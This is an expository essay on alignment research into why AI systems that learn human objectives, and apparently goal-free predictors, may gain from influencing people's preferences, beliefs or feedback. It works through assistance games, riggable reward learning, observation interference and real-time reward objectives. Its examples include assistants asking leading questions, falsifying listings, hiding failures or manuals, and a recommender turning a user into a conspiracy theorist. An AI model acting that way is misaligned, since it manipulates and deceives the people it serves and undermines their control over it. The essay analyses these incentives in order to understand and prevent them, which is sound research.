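# Incentives to influence human preferences in agents that learn human objectives and in predictors without goals

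## Two designs and the question of influence

Some AI systems infer what people want from their behavior and then act on the result. A recommender system infers a user's tastes from clicks, and a household robot might infer its owner's habits from what she eats for breakfast over a month. Because such a system's actions also affect the people it learns from, it can sometimes do better by changing what a person wants, says or approves of than by serving her existing preferences. One proposed solution is to build a predictor that has no objective in the world and only states how probable things are. But people read predictions and act on them, so a predictor changes people too, and those changes may later appear in the data its developers use to train the next version.

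An *objective-uncertain agent* acts to satisfy human preferences that it does not know and has to infer from human behaviour. A *goal-free predictor* states probabilities, and its training does not reward it for any outcome it might bring about. As an example, Ines has decided, on her doctor's advice, to eat less sugar, and her household uses both systems. Her household assistant, an objective-uncertain agent, plans the meals and orders the groceries. Her household forecaster, a goal-free predictor, does not order anything, but Ines or her doctor can ask it how likely she is to keep to the diet until summer. Both systems have the same records of her grocery orders, messages, and dinner ratings.

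### An agent that does not know its objective

The assistant's design addresses an old worry about fixed objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from her behaviour, does not solve the problem if the inferred function is simply copied into the robot. A robot that copied the reward function of people who want coffee in the morning would seek coffee for itself. In the paper's design, the robot instead has one permanent objective, the human's reward, which it pursues better as it learns what that reward is. Stuart Russell, a co-author, built his book *Human Compatible* (2019) around the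 same idea.

The formal version is the *assistance game*, a model in which a human and an AI, called the robot, share one reward function that only the human knows. The game starts with a random draw of a world state s and a parameter θ, which encodes what the human cares about and stays fixed throughout. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probabilities behind the draw. At every step each player chooses an action and sees what the other chose, and both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ the robot's. The world then moves to a new state and the players choose again, with later rewards discounted. Because both receive the same reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so the designer doesn't need to reward teaching or learning separately.

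Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show how a human's action can give a robot evidence about her preferences. The two make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Before the human moves, the robot's average estimate of θ is 1/2, so 90 of one kind are worth 45 in expectation and the even split is worth 50. Suppose the human makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. When she does, the robot's belief narrows to that range and its average estimate falls to 1/6, so 90 staples are worth 75 in expectation and the even split is still worth 50.

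The robot's inference is only as good as its model of how she chooses. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she made two staples, a robot that expects her always to take the larger immediate reward would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, when the even split would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each and give up the 0.02. So even in a fully cooperative game, a person may change her behaviour because a learner is watching. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot keeps a probability distribution over possible goals and updates it after each human action. How far it should update also depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done if her goal had been different.

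Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. In the household, each grocery order or complaint therefore matters to the assistant's later choices because it may change the state of the kitchen and because it shifts the assistant's estimate of what Ines cares about. That estimate would have to cover health, taste, cost and the bother of cooking. Earlier researchers mostly used small grid worlds with around ten possible values of θ or fewer, whereas the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10^400.

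### A predictor with no outcome to prefer

The forecaster has a narrower job, which is to estimate how probable a statement is given the data on record. The usual ideal for this estimate is the *Bayesian posterior*. To compute it, one starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data, and then reweights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the data.

Two hypotheses about Ines are equally probable at the start. If the diet has become a habit, she skips dessert on 80 per cent of evenings; if it is a passing resolution, she skips it on 40 per cent. (The numbers are made up.) Her records show that she skipped dessert on four of the last five evenings. That result has a probability of about 0.41 under the habit hypothesis and 0.08 under the resolution hypothesis, so the posterior probability of a habit is 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.08), or 0.84. The probability that she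 skips dessert tomorrow is then 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.4, or roughly 0.74, regardless of whether skipping it would be good for her.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a large-scale predictor of this kind. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability of y, given a prior and a fixed dataset. They call it disinterested because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. To achieve this, they use consequence-invariant training, in which no update and no choice between models depends on the effects of deploying the model's answers. They distinguish predicting what agents will do, including how they will react to a forecast, from choosing a forecast in order to get a reaction. They want the predictor only to predict, and they leave any choosing to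 the *scaffold*, the ordinary program code that decides which questions to ask the predictor and which answers to release.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal from the same group, argues that such a system would have little room to steer anyone. Under the ideal training objective, each query has exactly one correct probability, so a system that always returned it could not choose a different number for the sake of its effects. The paper concedes that a real neural network only approximates this ideal, which leaves some room for influence. Even the ideal can be wrong about the world. With a bad prior or little data, the correct posterior for Ines may be inaccurate.

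Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained on log-likelihood, which scores it on the probability it gave to what actually happened, has no such preference, but one trained with double weight on a single class does. By this definition, a developer could give the forecaster a goal without noticing, for instance by counting its errors twice on the days when Ines keeps to her diet. The forecaster would then overestimate the chance that she keeps to it.

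Ines's messages raise a separate difficulty, because what she writes may be false. If she writes that she has given up chocolate, the dataset should record that she wrote it and leave open whether it is true. Fornasiere and colleagues call this step contextualization. In their example, the Sun does not go round the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. Without contextualization, a predictor trained on text learns what people tend to claim and the habits of persuasion that come with it. Bengio and colleagues give only a set of requirements for contextualization, not a finished algorithm, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where the group works, announced an honest predictor without goals of its own. That predictor is still a design with a safety argument.

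### Four things a system can change

Either system could change Ines, and it matters what it changes. The assistant might wear down her wish to eat less sugar, which changes what she *wants*. It might persuade her that the doctor exaggerated, which changes what she *believes*. If it stops ordering biscuits, she will eat fewer, which changes what she *does* but not what she wants or believes. And it might ask for a rating right after the best dinner of the week, which changes only her *feedback*.

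Formal models often lump some of these together. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses θ for a person's whole cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates outcomes. This suits the paper's question, which is whose evaluation should count when a person changes. It is less helpful for seeing where a system's gains come from, because those depend on what the system's score measures.

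In the original game, the assistant's reward depends on a fixed θ and on what happens in the house. A five-star rating matters to it only as evidence about θ. If Ines really does care most about her health, the assistant may gain from an empty biscuit tin and will gain nothing from flattering her into a better rating. If the developers instead train the assistant directly on ratings, flattery increases its reward, and an empty biscuit tin does so only if Ines approves of it.

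Scoring an assistant on a user's eventual satisfaction gives it another way to gain from influencing her. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about health leads to more satisfaction than urging good habits. It supports her unhealthy eating, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. The assistant gains by changing what she believes and wants, without any false rating. Carroll and colleagues credit Russell with the general argument that a system which simply maximises people's future satisfaction will try to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

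A predictor scored on accuracy after people have seen its output, by contrast, scores higher when those people are more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose developers measure how well it predicts clicks. Its score rises if its predictions improve, but also if users' interests shift towards something easier to predict or if the users who are hard to predict leave. When users leave, the average user changes even though no individual has come to want anything new. The diet forecaster would score best if Ines always gave up by the tenth of the month, or if she never gave up. Her happiness with the forecast would not affect its score.

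People also change their behaviour on their own initiative, so a change in what someone does is weak evidence of a change in what she wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences and learns from their demonstrations. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, and a person can sometimes get a better result by misrepresenting her preferences in her demonstrations. If Ines's husband shares the assistant and wants pudding, he might order more than he would eat to shift the household average.

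### When a gain becomes an incentive

A system may never adopt a behaviour that would improve its performance. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

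Suppose the forecaster issues a forecast every month, Ines reads it, and its developers score it against what she then eats. Suppose a gloomy forecast in January discourages her, and by February she has given up and become very easy to predict. There is then an incentive for gloom if the accuracy gained from February onward outweighs any accuracy lost in January. A learning rule that adjusts the forecaster using only the current month's score would never credit the January forecast with the February gain, so the incentive stays hidden from that learner. Now suppose the developers run twenty forecasters in twenty households for a year and keep the most accurate. This is an *outer loop*, a process that compares trained models by their results and keeps some of them. It takes the February gain into account and so reveals the incentive, even though nobody changed the scoring rule or set out to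 reward gloom.

Even then, the forecaster may not pursue it. The effect of gloom on Ines may be too hard to learn, the forecaster may have too little data, or another strategy may improve its score more. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a system's good behaviour is poor evidence about its incentives, since limited ability or luck can produce the same behaviour. They built deliberately simple test environments for that reason.

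Carroll and colleagues give a stricter definition of when an objective itself rewards influence. Because people change anyway, they compare each policy with a baseline of doing nothing. A policy influences a person if her preferences, in their broad sense, develop differently than they would have under that baseline. The objective creates an incentive when every policy that is best for it has this effect. The same test can be applied to feedback, so there is an *incentive to influence* when every policy that is best for the system's objective changes people's preferences or feedback, compared with doing nothing. If even one of the best policies leaves Ines as she would have been, there is no incentive. The definition does not distinguish good influence from bad. An assistant that teaches her to cook, and so to like vegetables, could also meet it.

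Influence can occur with no incentive behind it. An accurate weather forecast changes what people believe and whether they carry umbrellas, but not whether it rains, so the weather forecaster is equally accurate whether or not anyone listens. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. When it works, drivers brake and the predicted crash never happens, so the warning changes behaviour for the better and makes itself false. They also caution that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to *preserve* them. Usually it shouldn't have one, because people ought to be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence. For example, nothing has gone wrong if the forecaster correctly tells Ines that she mostly lapses after late dinners and she starts eating earlier.

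Her diet is still a harder case than the weather, because Ines can read the forecast and change what she eats. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues raises the same problem with election forecasts, which can influence the result. When a forecast can affect its own outcome, there may be several numbers that would each turn out to be accurate if the forecaster gave them, and some may be much worse for Ines than others.

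The assistant learns from Ines, acts on her life and aims to satisfy her. When does its best course include changing what she wants or what she tells it, and how much less useful would it be if its designers ruled that out? The forecaster has no goal, but its answers still affect her. Whether it differs from the assistant in this respect depends on whether its developers can keep the effects of those answers out of everything that later shapes it, including next year's training data and their own choice of which forecaster to keep.

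## How learning an objective from people can reward steering their answers

Suppose Ines's assistant has to choose between lentil soup and lasagne for her dinner. It does not know which she prefers and gives each possibility a probability of one half. If she prefers the soup, serving it is worth 6 to her. If she prefers the lasagne, serving it is worth 10. The dish she does not prefer is worth 0. If the assistant doesn't ask, it does best to serve the lasagne, which is worth 5 on average. If it asks her plainly and she answers truthfully, she always gets the dish she prefers, and the average rises to (6 + 10) / 2 = 8.

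The assistant could also ask a leading question. Suppose that "The lasagne is already in the oven, is that all right?" always gets a yes, whatever Ines prefers. An assistant that takes answers at face value would conclude from the yes that she prefers lasagne, serve it and score the dinner at 10, so it asks the leading question rather than the plain one. A Bayesian assistant that knows everyone says yes to this question would learn nothing from the answer and still give each preference a probability of one half. It would serve lasagne and expect a score of 5, so it asks the plain question. After the leading question, Ines would get lasagne from either assistant, worth 5 to her on average, although the face-value assistant would score it at 10.

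### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of this difference. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while it is already acting on it, because such an agent can choose actions for their effect on what it will learn. Its history h is the full sequence of its actions and observations. A *learning process*, written ρ, is any rule that gives, for each complete history, a probability P(R | h, ρ) for each candidate reward function R. The agent then chooses the policy π with the highest value:

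V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The agent scores each history by the reward functions it would hold at the end of that history. It can therefore raise V either by doing well under a given reward function or by reaching a history after which ρ gives more weight to a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

A learning process is *riggable* if the reward function it yields on average depends on the agent's policy. It is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history onward, that average is the same for every policy. *Uninfluenceable* is a stronger condition. It requires a fixed rule η that attaches reward functions to environments, so that the agent's beliefs about its reward come only from its beliefs about which environment μ it is in:

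P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer fixes the child's reward function. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If all four combinations of answers are equally probable, the process is unriggable, because the average reward function is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence the process, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

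An agent can do a good deal of damage by influencing its reward function, even if the average reward function stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that is assigned a side by a coin toss and rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it earns 1 when its opponent wins. The swap doesn't change the average reward function, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

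Similarly, suppose Ines's assistant can ask her a dinner question so confusing that she answers at random. The face-value assistant expects her to say "soup" half the time and "lasagne" half the time, as it would with the plain question, so it scores both questions at 8. But her random answers match her preference only half the time, so she gets 4 on average, less than if the assistant had not asked.

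| Question | Score the face-value assistant expects | What Ines gets from it on average | What she gets from the Bayesian, which expects the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leading, always "lasagne" | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Confusing, random answer | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a richer set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history and therefore the same best behaviour. So an uninfluenceable process could also make the chess player lose on purpose, if η assigned the wrong reward functions to the environments. Uninfluenceability stops the agent from changing what it is learning about, but the designer still has to choose η well.

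The forum post *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, which uses "wireheading" to mean gaining reward by tampering with its source, gives a more concrete example. A bot guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who are entitled to enter. It checks whether they are entitled by asking for a password. The bot gains reward by telling users the password and then asking them for it, so its own actions produce the answers it is supposed to learn from.

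### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable learner may steer its learning even when doing so lowers its reward under every reward function it might end up with. For example, a child might learn its reward function by asking one parent which career to pursue, where the mother will certainly answer "banker" and the father will certainly answer "doctor". Asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The banker reward function gives 9 if the child asks the mother and 10 if it asks the father, while the doctor reward function gives 0 and 1. Asking the father is therefore better under either function. The child still asks the mother, because it then ends up with the banker reward function and a reward of 9, whereas asking the father would leave it with the doctor reward function and a reward of 1.

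Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never gives up reward for certain in this way. The best policy for a riggable process may not either, but every riggable process has some relabelling of its reward functions that makes the best policy certain to lose reward under all of them. The relabelling changes what each function rewards but not the structure of the learning.

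They also trained agents in a small grid world with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. The agent can walk to some money (worth 10 under the banker's reward function), to a stethoscope (worth 1 under the doctor's), or to either parent, and each step subtracts 0.1. If it asks neither parent, its reward function stays an equal mix of the banker's and the doctor's. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose reward function depends only on what the mother would say if asked, which they stipulated was the correct reward function.

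When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the comparison agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The riggable agent scored 9.5 because it walked to the mother first. Its reward function changed only after it heard an answer, even if that answer was predictable. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable agent avoided them, kept its half-and-half reward function and took the money. It scored 4.9 by that function but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. The comparison agent collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

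In a third set-up all four combinations of answers were equally probable, so the process was unriggable but open to influence. The agent asked the father, who stood closer, and rated its policy at 5.2. By the mother's standard the policy was worth 2.45, whereas the comparison agent made the longer walk to her and earned 5.0. The experimenters built these worlds to illustrate the definitions, so the results show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the predicted behaviour when it is available, but not how often it is available in practice.

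Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to avoid rigging must therefore rigorously define in advance what will count as evidence of a person's preferences. That is a problem for a household assistant, since Ines would presumably want to correct it as she uses it.

### Why a Bayesian gains nothing from a leading question

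The assistance game avoids rigging because the assistant treats Ines's preference as a fact that was there before it asked. Let θ be the dish she prefers, q the question and o her answer. By Bayes' rule the posterior is P(θ | o, q) = P(o | θ, q) P(θ) / P(o | q). Weighting each posterior by the probability of the answer that leads to it, and summing over answers, gives

Σ P(o | q) P(θ | o, q) = P(θ) Σ P(o | θ, q) = P(θ)

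The last step holds because, for a given θ, the probabilities of the possible answers add up to 1. So the assistant's expected posterior equals its prior, whatever it asks. It can expect to become more certain, but not more certain of lasagne in particular. If it is sure in advance that a question will produce the answer "lasagne", that answer will not change its beliefs.

A question can still be useful, as the same example shows. Let b be the probability that Ines prefers lasagne. The best dinner is worth the larger of 6(1 − b) and 10b, so its value plotted against b forms a V with its lowest point at b = 3/8. The answer to a question may change b from 1/2, but the average of its possible new values is still 1/2. Because the graph is V-shaped, the average value of dinner across those possibilities is never below its value at b = 1/2. The plain question moves b to 0 or 1, where dinner is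 worth 6 or 10, and so yields 8 on average. The leading question leaves b at 1/2 and yields 5.

Milder pressure gives scores in between. Suppose that when Ines prefers soup, she says so 60 per cent of the time and otherwise agrees to lasagne. The Bayesian hears "soup" with probability 0.3 and serves soup, worth 6. If she says "lasagne", b rises to about 0.71 and lasagne is worth about 7.1, so the average is 6.8. The face-value assistant would score this question at 8.8. As the pressure increases, the Bayesian's score falls from 8 to 5 and the face-value assistant's rises from 8 to 10.

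The derivation assumes that the prior P(θ) is the same whichever question the assistant asks, and that P(o | θ, q), the assistant's model of how Ines answers, is correct. The first assumption fails if asking a question can change what Ines prefers.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use causal diagrams to reach a matching result. An agent that learns the intended reward function directly, as in the assistance game, has only one instrumental reason to affect the data people give it, which is to make those data more informative about that function. The result depends on further conditions, for example that the data affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If Ines's answer also reaches her husband, who does the shopping, the assistant may have a reason to shape it that is unrelated to learning. They also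 warn that seeking information can itself be harmful, as when an agent forcefully interrogates a user. The assistant in the example would accept a loss of up to 3 to get a plain answer, and only the downsides its reward function counts, such as Ines's annoyance, limit how it gets one.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose the Bayesian assistant wrongly believes that people answer leading questions as truthfully as plain ones. It expects 8 from either, so it has no reason to prefer the leading question, but any small convenience could lead it to ask that one. If it does, it hears "lasagne", becomes certain that Ines wants it, and gives her a dinner worth 5 on average.

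The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a general argument about this in the discussion under Armstrong's (2016) forum post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. He argued that if an AI takes a statement at face value because it fails to model its own influence on the speaker, it will not plan to use that influence either. Another commenter, jessicata, gave a numerical example. An AI thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin, which is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. It wrongly assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it has given them the drug. It therefore expects giving heroin to be worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and to bring no extra information, so it refrains.

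This seems right about deliberate steering towards an easy objective, but an assistant with a wrong model can also favour a leading question because it expects to learn more from it. Suppose the assistant believes that people are vague when asked plainly, answering correctly only 80 per cent of the time, but always answer a leading question truthfully. It then calculates that the plain question is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 6.4 and the leading one 8, so it asks the leading question every night. Ines gets 5, when a truthful answer to the plain question would have given her 8.

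Armstrong replied with a harder case, in which the AI predicts people's reactions accurately but still models them as perfectly rational. If someone is forced to take heroin and then asks for more, such an AI concludes that the person really likes being forced to take heroin. In the dinner example, the assistant foresees that Ines will agree to lasagne if it mentions the oven, and infers that she prefers lasagne whenever someone has mentioned the oven. Her preference is then a fixed but complicated fact. The expected posterior still equals the prior, because the assistant was certain of this conditional preference from the start. It mentions the oven and expects 10. The algebra cannot exclude this outcome, because the fault lies in which preferences the designer's model includes and the probabilities it assigns them.

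Christiano thought that nobody would sensibly write such a model down, but writing a good one is hard. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes θ, so it cannot learn from data within the model how answers depend on preferences, and the designer has to specify that link. A common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, which assumes that people choose better options more often, especially when the difference is large. It does not describe answers that the agent has tampered with. In the 2016 discussion, jessicata added that no amount of data may be able to separate some explanations of behavior, since a person who likes apples and one who eats them out of irrational habit can behave identically. A contributor to the forum thread *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, who likes the approach, says that nobody has a satisfactory model of how preferences relate to observations.

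Too much suspicion also does harm. An assistant that mistakes the plain question for a leading one will discard an honest "soup" and serve lasagne, which puts Ines back at 5. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues point out that a learner that wrongly judges a correction to be uninformative will ignore it.

### Hiding things from a person whose preferences are fixed

An assistant can have reasons to control what a person sees even when its model is correct and θ is fixed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared reward function of the original game but lets each player see only part of the world. An assistant's action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative view.

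If the assistant knows nothing that the human does not, the two can always do as well as possible without interference. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which gives a payoff of 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only if the installation worked, and the average payoff is 1/2. The assistant therefore gains by revealing its failures, whereas training on human ratings can reward hiding them.

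An assistant with private knowledge may need to limit what the human sees. Suppose she is choosing from a list of software versions, only some of which work with her other programs. The assistant knows which ones work, but can only delete entries from the list. Every optimal pair of policies has it delete the incompatible versions. Each deletion, taken alone, removes information, but if she knows the assistant's policy, the shortened list is more useful to her than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is never necessary when judged over the whole policy rather than by single actions. The assistant also doesn't need to delete entries if it can tell her which versions work, although Emmons and colleagues note that messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

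An assistant may also falsify what someone sees in order to learn what she wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a great deal whether a machine uses graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the make of the ordinary ones. Both machines on offer are ordinary, so her choice would reveal only which make she prefers. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a graphics machine and an ordinary one on her behalf. Its best response is to alter the listing so that one of the ordinary machines looks like a graphics machine, and watch what she picks. The assistant therefore has an incentive to influence her feedback. The expected-posterior argument does not rule this out, because the assistant gains by making her choice more informative.

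She could avoid this by using her choice as a code, picking the first machine to mean "graphics", but Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible. The incentive goes away if the two can exchange messages freely. The example was chosen with an assistant in mind that makes many decisions, so that asking about each one would be a nuisance.

Human error can also reward an assistant for withholding information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The full manual gives the exact values. A short summary says only which setting is better, so someone who reads only the summary expects the better one to be worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when the gap between the options looks small. With the rationality parameter set to 1, she gets about 3.93 on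 average with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual, even though neither of them has private information.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, with 30,000 trials per setting. Each product's value was the sum of two random attributes. The simulated person saw one attribute of every product, and the assistant saw the other attribute of some of them and could remove products from view. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself. When the person was more rational, hiding too many products wasted the person's own information. If the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the payoff, and hiding helped more as the assistant knew more.

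The paper models people with formulas and leaves tests with human subjects to future research. Its assistants share the human's reward function exactly, so they hide things only for her benefit. A user would find it hard to tell such an assistant from one that hides things for worse reasons. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers show users when an assistant interferes and let them override it.

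## When the preferences themselves can be changed

The Bayesian assistant gained nothing from a leading question because it could learn Ines's existing preference between soup and lasagne but not change it. But real tastes can change. If the assistant plans her meals and serves lasagne every evening for a month, she may come to love it or get sick of it. Once the assistant's actions can change what she prefers, and not only what she says, knowing exactly how she answers questions no longer removes its reason to influence her.

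### A decision process in which preferences move

The usual model of a system that acts over time is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues generalise it to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which has a whole family of reward functions, one for each value of θ that the person might have. The transition function becomes

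T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s while the person has θ, leads to state s′ and leaves the person with θ′. A single action can therefore change both the kitchen and Ines's θ.

Each reward function R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person has a different θ. The model can therefore represent how Ines, as she is now, views a future in which she loves lasagne and gets it every evening, whether she welcomes that future or finds it dismal.

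The comparison with doing nothing that defines influence can now be written as a formula. Let π_noop be the policy of doing nothing at every step. Over a horizon of H steps, a policy π influences the person if it changes how probable the possible sequences of θ are:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

This definition includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a recommender only for behaving randomly. The recommender gains nothing from changing its users, but if random recommendations do change them, Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence, because every successful optimiser of that objective would change its users. Earlier definitions based on causal diagrams would treat the change as accidental.

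The baseline is harder to define in practice, because a news site has to show its readers something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues take the baseline to be what a ranking by readers' votes would show, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores a step 10 if the recommender does nothing and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores a step −100 if it does nothing and 100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory.

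Suppose the recommender adds up the scores that Bob gives at each step, using the θ he has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward* objective:

U = Σ R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step, which Bob still judges in his natural state, and 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but influence earns more over three (100 against 30), and its lead grows with each further step. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

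Discounting later rewards, as the original assistance game does, helps Bob only if the discount is steep. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the reward from the step before, then with the payoffs above, influence yields a higher total reward whenever γ exceeds 0.55.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement optimize something close to the real-time objective. Each click counts as a reward and reflects the user's state of mind at that moment, including any change that earlier recommendations caused.

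### No policy that suits every version of Bob

Bob's natural self would object to what the recommender did. He wants no conspiracy theories, even at times when he would enjoy them. His other self wants them always, even at times when he would not. Over three steps, the two selves and the real-time objective give these totals:

| Policy | Scored throughout by natural Bob | Scored throughout by the conspiracy theorist | Scored by whichever Bob is present |
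|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show them | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call a decision process *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Formally, no policy π maximises the expected value of Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for every reachable θ. A policy that was best by all of these reward functions would be a natural choice, whichever of the person's possible selves had the authority to decide. When there is no such policy, a designer who picks an objective also picks which self's judgment counts.

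The numbers alone do not justify siding with natural Bob, as most readers will. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case in which Diana is tired on the couch and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has worked out, she scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. The two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and payoffs, so no formula that uses only this information can justify both nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone.

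Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description would separate the two cases by including details the model leaves out, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false. But they doubt that designers can write down everything relevant or get people to express it as scores. This problem is more serious for a general assistant than for a system with one task, because a general assistant handles both cases like Bob's and cases like Diana's.

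Another reply is to treat θ as part of the state, like the contents of the fridge, and use one reward function that depends on it. This is mathematically valid, but the designer still has to decide which self's scores the function will contain. If each step is scored by the preferences the person has at the time, the result is the real-time objective again, and optimizing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

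One could also defend the real-time objective by arguing that natural Bob's −100 is not low enough, because if he really dreaded the change, he would give it a score that outweighed any later enjoyment. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Adding up scores from different selves also causes trouble when the selves agree. Carroll and colleagues construct a person whose initial self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Under the real-time objective, the system still influences her at every step but the last, because the influenced self gives higher scores to everything. Over three steps it earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for doing nothing. The higher scores may mean that she is happier or only that she rates everything more generously.

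### Why a long horizon favours influence

Bob's case is an instance of a more general result. Carroll and colleagues consider a process with a finite number of states, no randomness in its transitions, and two reward parameters, θ₀ and θ₁. The person starts with θ₀. The system can move her to θ₁ only by taking a particular influence action in a particular reachable state, and she can never move back. Let s* be the state that follows that action, and let

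r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) U(π over the first h steps, starting from s and θ), as h → ∞

be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. Their Theorem 1 has a single condition, which is that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s*, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where s₀ is the starting state, ε is a positive margin, and the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never take the influence action. In words, the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn per step from the person as she was. If so, then for a long enough horizon every policy that is best for real-time reward influences her.

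In the proof, the system may lose reward on the way to the state where it can influence the person and when it acts, but this loss does not grow with the horizon. Afterwards, the system gains more than ε per step on average, so over a long enough horizon the total gain exceeds the loss. There are only finitely many alternatives without influence, so a single horizon is long enough for influence to outperform all of them.

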